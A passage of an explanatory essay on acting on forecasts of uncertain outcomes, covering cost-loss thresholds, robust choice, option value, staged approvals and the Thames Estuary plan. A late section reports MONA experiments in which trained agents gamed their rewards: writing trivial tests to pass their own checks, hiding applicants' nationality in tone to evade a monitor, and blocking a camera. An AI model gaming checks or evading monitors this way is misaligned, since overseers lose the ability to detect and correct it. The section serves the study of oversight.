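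If the crop is worth £200, the threshold drops to 5%. The base rate of 6% is now above it, so without a forecast she protects the crop every night, at £10 a night. The first forecaster becomes useful because she can skip protection on nights when the forecast is 4%. Her average nightly cost is then £9 (½ × 0.04 × £200 + ½ × £10), which saves her £1 a night.

The table adds two more calibrated forecasters and gives the skill of all four against the base rate.

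| Forecasts | Skill | Saving per night if L = £100 | Saving per night if L = £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% or 8%, equally often | 0.7% | £0 | £1.00 |
| 2% two-thirds of the time, otherwise 14% | 5.7% | £1.33 | £4.00 |
| 0% a quarter of the time, otherwise 8% | 2.1% | £0 | £2.50 |
| 5% nine times in ten, otherwise 15% | 1.6% | £0.50 | £0 |

A forecaster who says 0% or 8% has a better Brier score than one who says 5% or 15%, but the first forecaster's predictions are worthless to a grower with £100 at stake. With £200 at stake, the first forecaster is more useful than the second. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates the quality of forecasts (how well they match events) from their value to the people who use them. A score alone can't show that a forecast is good enough, because that also depends on the user's threshold for acting.

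### What the Brier score assumes about users

The Brier score measures value for an unusual group of users, who all have the same L and whose ratios of C to L are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given a probability p, each user expects to pay the smaller of C and pL, which averages L(p − p²/2) over the group. If the forecaster is calibrated and the base rate is b, the forecasts save the group an average of L/2 times their variance, and perfect forecasts would save L/2 times b(1 − b). The ratio of the first saving to the second is the Brier skill, so the 5.7% in the table means that the forecasts save such a group 5.7% of what perfect forecasts would.

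The Brier score gives equal weight to every cost-loss ratio (the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent), but real users are not spread evenly across these ratios. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. Seven-eighths of the Brier score's weight goes to ratios higher than any of these. For forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead, the Brier skill was only 6%, yet the users who gained most got about 60% of the benefit they would have got from perfect forecasts.

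*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared an AI weather model with a leading physical model on simulated decisions in Europe. At a lead time of 15 days, the two models had similar scores for temperature. Following the AI model to protect hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, cost up to 15% less than following the physical model, but it cost up to 11% more for crops that mild cold damages. These percentages are rough because the researchers invented the cost figures and checked each model against a different weather record. Still, the difference between crops shows why a buyer should test forecasts on her own decision.

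*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that more accurate forecasts don't always lead to better returns. It scored AI models on 1,367 events, mostly sports, and simulated a $1 bet on each market using the models' forecasts. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187, but its bets returned only 94 cents per dollar. Grok-4 ranked second of the five main models on Brier score and fourth on returns, although the margins of error on returns were wide.

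### Thresholds that the water forecast can reach

A calibrated forecaster can save a user money only if some forecasts fall above her threshold for acting and others fall below it. As lead time grows, forecasts move towards the base rate and fall on both sides of fewer users' thresholds.

Weather forecasts show how much probabilities can widen this range. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusual warmth one day ahead had value for ratios of C to L between 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble, which turns many forecasts into probabilities, had value between 0.01 and 0.71. From day 7, the ensemble's value shifted towards lower ratios. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that every model tested had less economic value at longer lead times.

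For the water authority, the 60% forecast means a 40% chance of a shortage, compared with a base rate of 45%. Suppose the board is considering three measures in addition to the plan. Most measures prevent only part of the damage, so L here is the loss that the measure would prevent. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented in a shortage | C/L | Choice at 45% | Choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
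| Emergency pumps | £5 million | £50 million | 10% | Buy | Buy |
| Pipeline to a neighbour | £84 million | £200 million | 42% | Build | Don't build |
| Desalination plant | £130 million | £200 million | 65% | Don't build | Don't build |

The forecast changes only the decision about the pipeline. Leaving the pipeline out saves £4 million on average if 40% is right (£84 million − 0.40 × £200 million), but costs £6 million on average if the base rate is right.

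The board's staff can report how much each choice depends on the forecast. If they think the true chance of a shortage is between 30% and 50%, the board should accept any measure with a cost-to-loss ratio below 30% and reject any with a ratio above 50%. Only measures in between require a more precise forecast. The board can also use the report to see whether a choice would change if a builder's quote rose by a fifth.

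A board that fears a large loss more than the loss's average cost suggests should act at a lower probability. Richardson's approach sets the threshold at the probability of loss where the board would be indifferent between paying for protection and taking the risk. If the board would pay for the pipeline even at a 35% chance of a shortage, the forecast no longer affects that decision either.

The plan as a whole needs a different comparison, because it reduces the chance of a shortage but doesn't eliminate it. If the plan costs £900 million and a shortage would cost £3 billion, the plan has to cut the chance of a shortage by at least 30 percentage points to pay for itself. If that chance is 40% with the plan, it would have to be at least 70% without it. The 60% forecast gives no information about the chance without the plan, which depends on the plan's causal effect.

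### Small errors near the threshold

Miscalibration costs a user money only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of her threshold, C/L. The extra cost is then |r − C/L| × L, where r is the true rate.

The grower with £200 at stake and a threshold of 5% would do better to protect every night than to follow the first forecaster if frost came 6% of the time after a forecast of 4%, even if the forecasts of 8% were correct. Following the forecasts would cost an average of £11 a night (½ × £12 + ½ × £10), compared with £10 for protecting every night. The error of two percentage points would turn a saving of £1 a night into a loss of £1. Reliably detecting that error would take about 850 independent forecasts of 4%. ECMWF, Europe's main centre for medium-range forecasting, advises using the base rate to decide when forecasts have negative value.

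Much larger errors can be harmless. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain when the true rate is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing by trusting these forecasts, because correcting them would never change what she does.

Hu and Wu therefore measure calibration by its effect on decisions. For a given decision, they calculate how much a user would gain from having the forecasts corrected to the true rates. Their measure, the calibration decision loss, is the largest such gain over all possible decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it lies between the reliability term of the Brier score and twice that term's square root. Claude Opus had a reliability term of 0.012 in the Polymarket test, so the largest loss could be anywhere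 from 1.2% to 22% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A user who doesn't know whether her decision is the one most affected therefore can't assume from a small reliability term that her loss will be small.

This measure has a practical problem when every forecast is a slightly different number. Each number then appears only once in the record, so in hindsight a user could have chosen the right action every time. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can then seem badly calibrated, however large the sample. It proposes that users round forecasts before acting on them, so that each level has many outcomes. In one simple version, a record of 1,000 outcomes would support about ten levels. Rounding down to the nearest ten points would turn both the board's 40% and the base rate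 of 45% into 40%, so both would lead to the same choice about the pipeline.

### What the average of a range hides

The same reasoning applies to predicted ranges. Suppose one system predicts that demand in 2040 will be between 410 and 450 million litres a day, and another predicts between 350 and 510, with every value in each range equally likely. Both ranges have an average of 430.

If unused and missing capacity cost the same, the authority should build for 430 in either case. But suppose each million litres a day of unused capacity costs £1 million, and each million litres a day of missing capacity costs £9 million. Whether to build each extra million litres is then a small cost-loss decision, and building it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 10%. The authority should therefore build up to the level that demand has a 10% chance of exceeding.

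| Predicted range | Best capacity | Expected cost at best capacity | Expected cost of building for 430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 to 450 | 446 | £18 million | £50 million |
| 350 to 510 | 494 | £72 million | £200 million |

The broad range calls for much more capacity than the narrow one. An authority given only the average would build too little in both cases, and the mistake would cost four times as much with the broad range. If the broad range is right but the authority trusts the narrow one and builds for 446, its expected cost is £144 million, twice what it could have been.

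With these costs, the upper end of the system's 80% range matters most. The board should ask how often past outcomes exceeded that level, because a good average score can hide errors there. In Raeth and Ludwig's simulations of heat warnings, the two weather models had similar calibration overall, but following the AI model cost up to 9% less at the highest temperature thresholds and a lead time of ten days.

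### When nobody knows whether the forecast is calibrated

So far, the board has either treated the forecast as calibrated or known the size of its error, but it can do neither for 2040. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies how a cautious user should act when she has only a partial guarantee of calibration. She considers every set of true rates that the guarantee allows and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. This means acting on the forecast as stated if full calibration is guaranteed, and ignoring it and preparing for the worst outcome if there is no guarantee.

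Decision calibration, a weaker condition than full calibration, is enough to make trusting the forecast the cautious choice. Raeth and Ludwig describe it as a match between the losses a user expects when she follows the forecasts and the losses she actually incurs. But a supplier can't show that its fourteen-year forecasts meet even this condition without fourteen-year outcomes.

Different kinds of caution can also lead to different choices. Suppose the board's best guess is a 40% chance of a shortage, but it can't rule out anything from 30% to 50%. The pipeline costs £84 million. Going without it has an expected cost of £80 million at the best guess and £60 million to £100 million across the range.

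A board that acts on its best guess won't build the pipeline. A board that wants the lowest expected cost in the worst case will build it, because that cost is £84 million with the pipeline and £100 million without it. A third board might want to limit its regret, meaning how much more it pays than the best choice would have cost. Its regret could reach £24 million if it builds and £16 million if it doesn't, so it won't build.

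### Best guess or robust choice

Expected-utility theorists say the board should act on its best single set of probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) cites the philosopher John Broome, who concedes that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine precise probabilities. He still advises estimating them as well as possible and maximising expected value, because he considers the theory behind that rule so well founded.

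Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed an alternative to relying on forecasts, called robust decision making. Analysts run a computer model under many different assumptions and look for an option that does reasonably well in most of the runs. They also identify the assumptions under which each option fails. In an early study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous in such problems. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning among the method's uses.

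The main argument for robust choice is that the best option under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under another that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose the board has three climate models and two reservoir designs, with these expected total costs:

| Design | Wet model | Middle model | Dry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reservoir | £400 million | £500 million | £1,400 million |
| Large reservoir | £580 million | £600 million | £700 million |

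If the board gives the dry model a weight of 10% and splits the rest equally, the small reservoir has an expected cost of £545 million and the large one £601 million. A board that wants the lowest expected cost builds the small one. A board that wants a robust choice may prefer to pay £56 million more on average to halve the cost in the dry case. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) similarly defines robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better performance in the worst cases.

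An expected-utility theorist can reply that the calculation already includes the dry model. If a cost of £1,400 million would do the region more than twice the harm of £700 million, the board should count it as more than twice as bad, and the large reservoir may then be the better choice by expected utility too. Defenders of robust choice would answer that the result still depends on the 10%, which nobody can justify.

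The most serious objection to robust choice is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. Calling a plan robust because it copes in 70 of 100 simulated futures seems to treat those futures as equally likely. An analyst who added 50 dry futures in which the plan fails would cut its success rate to 47% without learning anything about the climate. Weighting sets of probabilities instead of futures doesn't obviously help. If the board weights each set by how likely it is to be the right one, it can average them into a single probability.

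Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that when evidence is vague, perhaps no single set of probabilities is correct. A weight on each set would then measure how much of the board's range of opinion supports an option, not the chance that the set is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is. Writers on robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

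They are more positive about looking for options that do tolerably well instead of options that come first most often. Suppose pipe repairs come first in 40% of the board's models, and each of two reservoir sizes comes first in 30%. Repairs come first most often, even though a reservoir is the best option in 60% of the models. If the board instead counts the models in which each option is acceptable, both reservoir sizes can be counted in all of that 60%.

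Experience can't yet settle the dispute. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust decision making is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of decisions made with it. Evidence that traditional methods do badly under deep uncertainty wouldn't show that robust decision making does better.

The board can still find out whether the dispute affects its choice. In the reservoir example, the large design has the lower expected cost whenever the dry model's weight is above about 17%. Robalino and Lempert similarly mapped which climate policy was better under different probabilities. If the board's hydrologists all give the dry model a weight well above 17%, the large reservoir is the better choice under both approaches. If they give it 10%, the board has to decide whether protection against being wrong about that number is worth £56 million.

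## Arranging oversight around a calibrated but diffuse forecast

So far the board has faced a single choice in December 2026, to adopt the plan or reject it. It could instead approve a small part of the plan, watch what happens and decide about the rest in 2029. With a forecast as diffuse as 60%, this can more than double its expected value.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves too many irreversible projects when better information will arrive later. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will build such roads too often, even if she doesn't mind risk, because she could still build the road later if she waited but can't restore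 an old forest once it's gone.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner who waits and learns can choose the better option in each possible future. One who decides without learning has to make the same choice for all of them. The difference is the option value:

Option value = E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build])

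E stands for the average over possible futures. The option value is never negative, because the best choice in each future is at least as good as any single choice applied to all of them. But the value is zero if the planner learns nothing by waiting, or if she can't postpone the decision.

Suppose the water plan gains £1,000 million if it succeeds and loses £1,200 million if it fails. At a 60% chance of success, approving it now has an expected value of 0.60 × £1,000 million − 0.40 × £1,200 million, or £120 million. Rejecting it has a value of zero.

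The board could run a two-year pilot first. The pilot costs 5, and the delay reduces the plan's later value by a tenth. The pilot's indicator is correct 80% of the time, whether the plan would succeed or fail.

| Pilot result | Chance | Contribution to expected value if the board then adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 56% | 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 = 38.4 |
| Bad | 44% | 0.12 × 100 − 0.32 × 120 = −26.4 |

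The board would adopt the plan only after a good result, so the pilot is worth 0.9 × 38.4 − 5, or about 29.6. If the indicator were right only 60% of the time, the pilot would be worth about 10.1, less than approving the plan immediately. The two choices are worth the same when the indicator is right about 62% of the time.

Economists use "option value" for two different amounts, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. The first is what learning is worth to a board that has already decided to wait, 23.8 with the 80% indicator. The second subtracts the cost of waiting, which is 6.2 here (5 for the pilot plus a tenth of 12), leaving a net gain of 17.6. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule for investors, who should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected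 value of the information. With the 60% indicator, learning is worth only 4.3, so the board should commit.

The pilot also makes the vote less sensitive to the forecast. This table uses the 80% indicator.

| Chance that the plan succeeds | Value of approving now | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −54 | 1.5 |
| 45% | −21 | 15.5 |
| 60% | 12 | 29.6 |
| 75% | 45 | 43.6 |

The pilot is the best choice for any probability between about 28% and 74%. Two advisers who put the plan's chances at 45% and 60% would disagree about approving it now, but both would start with the pilot. A sharp forecast of 90% or 10% would justify approving or rejecting the plan without a pilot.

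The 80% accuracy figure is the weak point, because an indicator's accuracy can be measured only on plans whose outcomes are already known. If an analyst tested the indicator on the 20 old plans and it was right on 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 56% to 94%, and the lower end is below the break-even point.

The three indicators proposed earlier for the water plan are much weaker than this one. On the same terms, waiting for planning consent would be worth 14.2, slightly more than approving now. Waiting for the leakage figure would be worth 8.6. Waiting for the price trial would be worth 5.8, because the board would adopt the plan whatever the trial found. Adding the leakage and price results to planning consent would not raise the 14.2, because the consent result would already have settled the decision.

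The calculation so far treats adoption as final. But reversibility is a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. Suppose the board could approve the whole plan now, get the same evidence after two years and then abandon the work. If abandoning it cost less than about 20, approving the plan now would be better than running the pilot, because it would avoid the delay. The authority might recover most of its money from pipes and pumps that it could use elsewhere, but not from a half-built dam.

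### Turning one approval into several

The board should rely on the system's forecasts only at lead times where the system has shown skill. If its record comes from ForecastBench, those lead times are a year at most. A forecast that surveyors will finish their work by autumn 2027 can help justify paying for the survey. The forecast for 2040 can't justify the dam in the same way, and the board can't divide the dam into one-year commitments. For that contract, the board has to rely on the base rate, engineers' evidence and a design that copes with a wide range of futures.

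A staged approval might look like this:

| Date | Money released | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | £50 million for a pilot, including leak repairs, site surveys and the planning application | The board has fixed the questions, indicators and thresholds |
| January 2029 | £200 million for land, roads and foundations | Planning consent, and a forecast of at least 55% |
| January 2031 | £700 million for the dam | Builders' bids within budget, and a forecast of at least 44% |

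At 55% the plan's expected value is about zero. The 2031 threshold is lower because by then the authority will have spent £200 million that it can't recover. After the delay, success is worth 90, failure costs 108, and stopping in 2031 costs 20. Going ahead is therefore better when 90p − 108(1 − p) is greater than −20, which means that p, the probability of success, is above 44%.

The board should set these thresholds in 2026, before anyone's job depends on the project. It also has to keep random variation from triggering them. If repeated runs of the system vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single run will fall below 55% about 16% of the time even when nothing has changed. An average of nine runs will do so about 0.1% of the time.

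Someone also needs the power to stop work between reviews. The board could let the authority's auditor suspend spending for 30 days and require a board vote to restart it. The project's manager and the AI supplier should be able to raise an alarm, but neither should be the only one who can, because raising one is against both their interests.

The board will find it easier to stop if it has an alternative. Suppose that after a bad pilot result it could switch to a smaller scheme worth 20. Keeping that scheme available would add about 7.9 to the value of the pilot (0.44 × 0.9 × 20), so the board could pay up to £79 million to protect the second site and keep its designs up to date.

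At each review the board should ask for the forecast again, probably from a newer model, since the old one may have been retired. The forecast could then change because of events or because the model is different. To separate the two effects, the board can ask the new model for one forecast based on the archived documents from 2026 and another based on the current ones. If its forecast is 50% from the archived documents and 56% from the current ones, the change of model lowered the original 60% forecast by 10 points and events raised it by 6. This is only approximate, because the new model's training data may include later events.

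### Planning for the date when a measure stops working

Staged approval still starts from one preferred plan. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, start from the possible measures and ask how long each would keep meeting the objectives. A measure reaches what they call its tipping point when it no longer meets them, and the date this happens is its sell-by date. Analysts only need a roughly correct date, which they estimate by running a model through many scenarios. This gives a range, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

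They then draw a map like a metro map, in which each line is a measure and each station is a chance to change to another. In their example, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Measures A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and measure C would do so in all but one. Measure B would last only about five years before planners had to switch again. A planner can use the map to compare the costs of the routes and see which first steps would rule out later ones.

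The plan also names signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are values that call for a new action. The latest safe date for a decision follows by subtraction:

Decision date = sell-by date of the present measure − time needed to plan and build the next one

Suppose the water authority's existing sources could fall short as early as 2034, and the reservoir takes seven years to build. To be safe, the authority would have to commit by 2027, before a two-year pilot could finish. But if emergency pumps would keep supply above demand for three more years, it could wait until 2030. The pumps would then give the board time to learn from the pilot before committing, in addition to supplying water.

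More than a single probability for 2040, the board therefore needs the AI system to give the earliest plausible date at which a source could fail and an honest estimate of how long the replacement will take.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are a real example. They include the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that staff close against tidal surges. In 2012 the Environment Agency published an adaptive plan for the estuary to the end of the century. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency reviews indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences every five years, and updates the plan every ten.

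The first full update, in 2023, changed several dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists them:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

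The 2012 plan had favoured two options for the barrier, upgrading it or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept every option open. It also corrected its estimate of how much tidal habitat the estuary would lose, from 1,200 hectares to 598. Without scheduled reviews, these errors could have gone uncorrected for decades.

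The record is also worrying because the deadline for choosing an option moved from 2050 to 2040 between 2012 and 2023, which cut the time left from 38 years to 17. In August 2026 senior officials told ministers that London may need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060 instead of by 2070, because staff are closing the gates more often than expected, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Greenwich Wire (2026). The replacement could take 30 years to build, so the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030. In the worst case, the safe date had already passed when the 2023 update set a deadline of 2040.

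The number of barrier closures is a signpost. Brand and Haigh report that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. The Financial Times reported that they could reach that level by 2035. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke observes that there were already 50 in 2013–14, which nobody had planned for. She would prefer a decision before 2040, and points out that the first barrier was completed 31 years after the flood that prompted it.

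Acting on a trigger also takes money and cooperation. Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* reports that replacing the barrier could cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion, and that nobody has settled who will pay. The upstream upgrades are supposed to reduce London's reliance on the barrier, but some people inside the Environment Agency, which owns only 12% of the estuary's defences, doubt that the agency can get enough landowners to take part.

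None of this proves that adaptive planning works better than a fixed plan. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an older argument that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and that even following one plan for decades can't without a rival plan to compare it with. London has only one estuary and one plan, so it lacks that comparison. Its record does show that reviews can find a mistaken date, and that finding it may still leave too little time to act.

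### Rewarding an AI agent for steps instead of results

Developers who train AI systems to make plans also have to decide how to handle distant outcomes. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn reward. The agent usually learns to maximise the reward for its current action plus all later rewards. If a later reward depends on a flawed measurement, the agent can learn early steps that exploit the flaw. For example, an agent rewarded for low reported leakage might learn to recommend moving meters away from the worst pipes. An overseer who didn't see why the meters had moved couldn't correct the agent.

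Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different reward. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises only this sum:

Reward for the present step + overseer's approval of that step

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps, so it gives the agent an incentive to take steps that look useful to the overseer, but none to prepare a trick that would raise its reward later.

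The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three settings. In two, they trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward affected the first step.

In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a hidden set of good ones. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

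In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's decisions became much worse, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

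The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far ahead learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward, and it won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and saw that it was brilliant only after the game had ended. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as flattering the overseer. The researchers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most cheating. Their experiments are also far shorter and simpler than a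 fourteen-year plan.

### What approval is worth when the overseer can't see far

The grid experiment offers some evidence that the board's approvals can be useful as rewards even though its foresight about 2040 is diffuse. When the researchers added random errors to the approvals, the most short-sighted agent did the task less reliably. Letting it count rewards a few more steps ahead restored its performance, and letting it count too many brought back the cheating. Even with large errors, some intermediate planning distance gave good results without cheating. But the experiment's approvals started from correct values for a good strategy, which no water board has.

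The kind of error in an overseer's judgement matters because averaging reduces only random error. Suppose one step would raise the plan's chance of success by 5 percentage points more than another. If the overseer's comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, she will prefer the better step 69% of the time. Averaging nine independent judgements would raise this to 93%. If all nine people share the same mistaken belief about rainfall, averaging won't correct it, and training will teach the agent to act on it. An overseer who knew only the base rate would approve every step equally, which would teach the agent nothing about 2040.

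MONA protects against hidden long-range tricks by not rewarding a step for its later results, so that protection doesn't depend on accurate foresight. MONA's usefulness for planning does depend on it, but the overseer can reduce this dependence by approving steps for qualities she can judge now. Even if she can't tell whether a step will prevent a shortage in 2039, she can see whether it tests an important assumption by 2028, keeps a second site available or would be cheap to undo.

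Farquhar and colleagues warn that if approvals come from a better forecaster, such as another AI system, that forecaster may foresee the trick and count it as success. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why. A forecaster could likewise foresee that the plan will change how staff record incidents, and so predict that no shortage will appear in the authority's returns.

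Basing approval on results is even riskier. When the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model then decided the loan, the hidden signalling came back. The board can therefore use the 2028 leakage figure to decide whether to continue, but the supplier would weaken MONA's protection by also using it to reward the agent that plans the repairs.

### What caution costs

Delay can do more harm than a bad plan. While the board runs its pilot, customers have less protection against drought, and building costs may rise. With the 80% indicator, the pilot is better than immediate approval unless delay destroys more than 56% of the plan's later value, but with a 65% indicator the limit is only 23%. Some losses could come all at once, for example if a house builder buys the reservoir site in 2028. The board should include these losses in the calculation, buy an option on the land,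 and do the cheap, reversible work during the wait. If the harm from delay would still outweigh the value of what the board could learn from the pilot, it should approve the plan now.

Reviews can also turn into a formality. Managers want to continue, the original sceptics leave, and each board finds a reason to overlook a missed threshold. If the board ignored half of all bad pilot results, the value of the pilot would fall from 29.6 to 17.7. If it ignored more than about 74% of them, immediate approval would have been better. One defence is to make stopping the default, so that money for the next stage lapses unless the board votes to release it and publishes its reasons. The Thames reviews did lead to real changes, but they involved changing a deadline on paper, which is easier than cancelling a contract.

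A series of small steps can commit the board to a project it would not have approved as a whole. In the staged plan, the forecast needed to justify continuing falls from 55% at the start to 44% after the first £200 million, and to about 27% halfway through building the dam. At that point, a forecast of 30% would justify spending the remaining money, even though it would not have justified starting the project. Ignoring past spending is what lowers the threshold, so it can't solve this problem. The board can instead put the most useful and resaleable work first, negotiate break clauses with builders, and leave the most specialised spending until last.

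Finally, some harms happen between reviews. A surge that got past the Thames Barrier would flood homes within hours, and an AI agent controlling a reservoir's valves could release too much water overnight. Reviews every two years can't prevent either. Protection against fast harms has to be in place beforehand, such as a physical limit on how far the valves open and an automatic cut-off that the agent can't change. Farquhar and colleagues similarly advise keeping each step in MONA safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage by itself. They concede that this may be a severe restriction for much more capable systems, and that nobody knows how severe. If the board can't limit the damage from a step, it has to decide before the agent takes that step whether to allow it, because a later review couldn't undo the harm.
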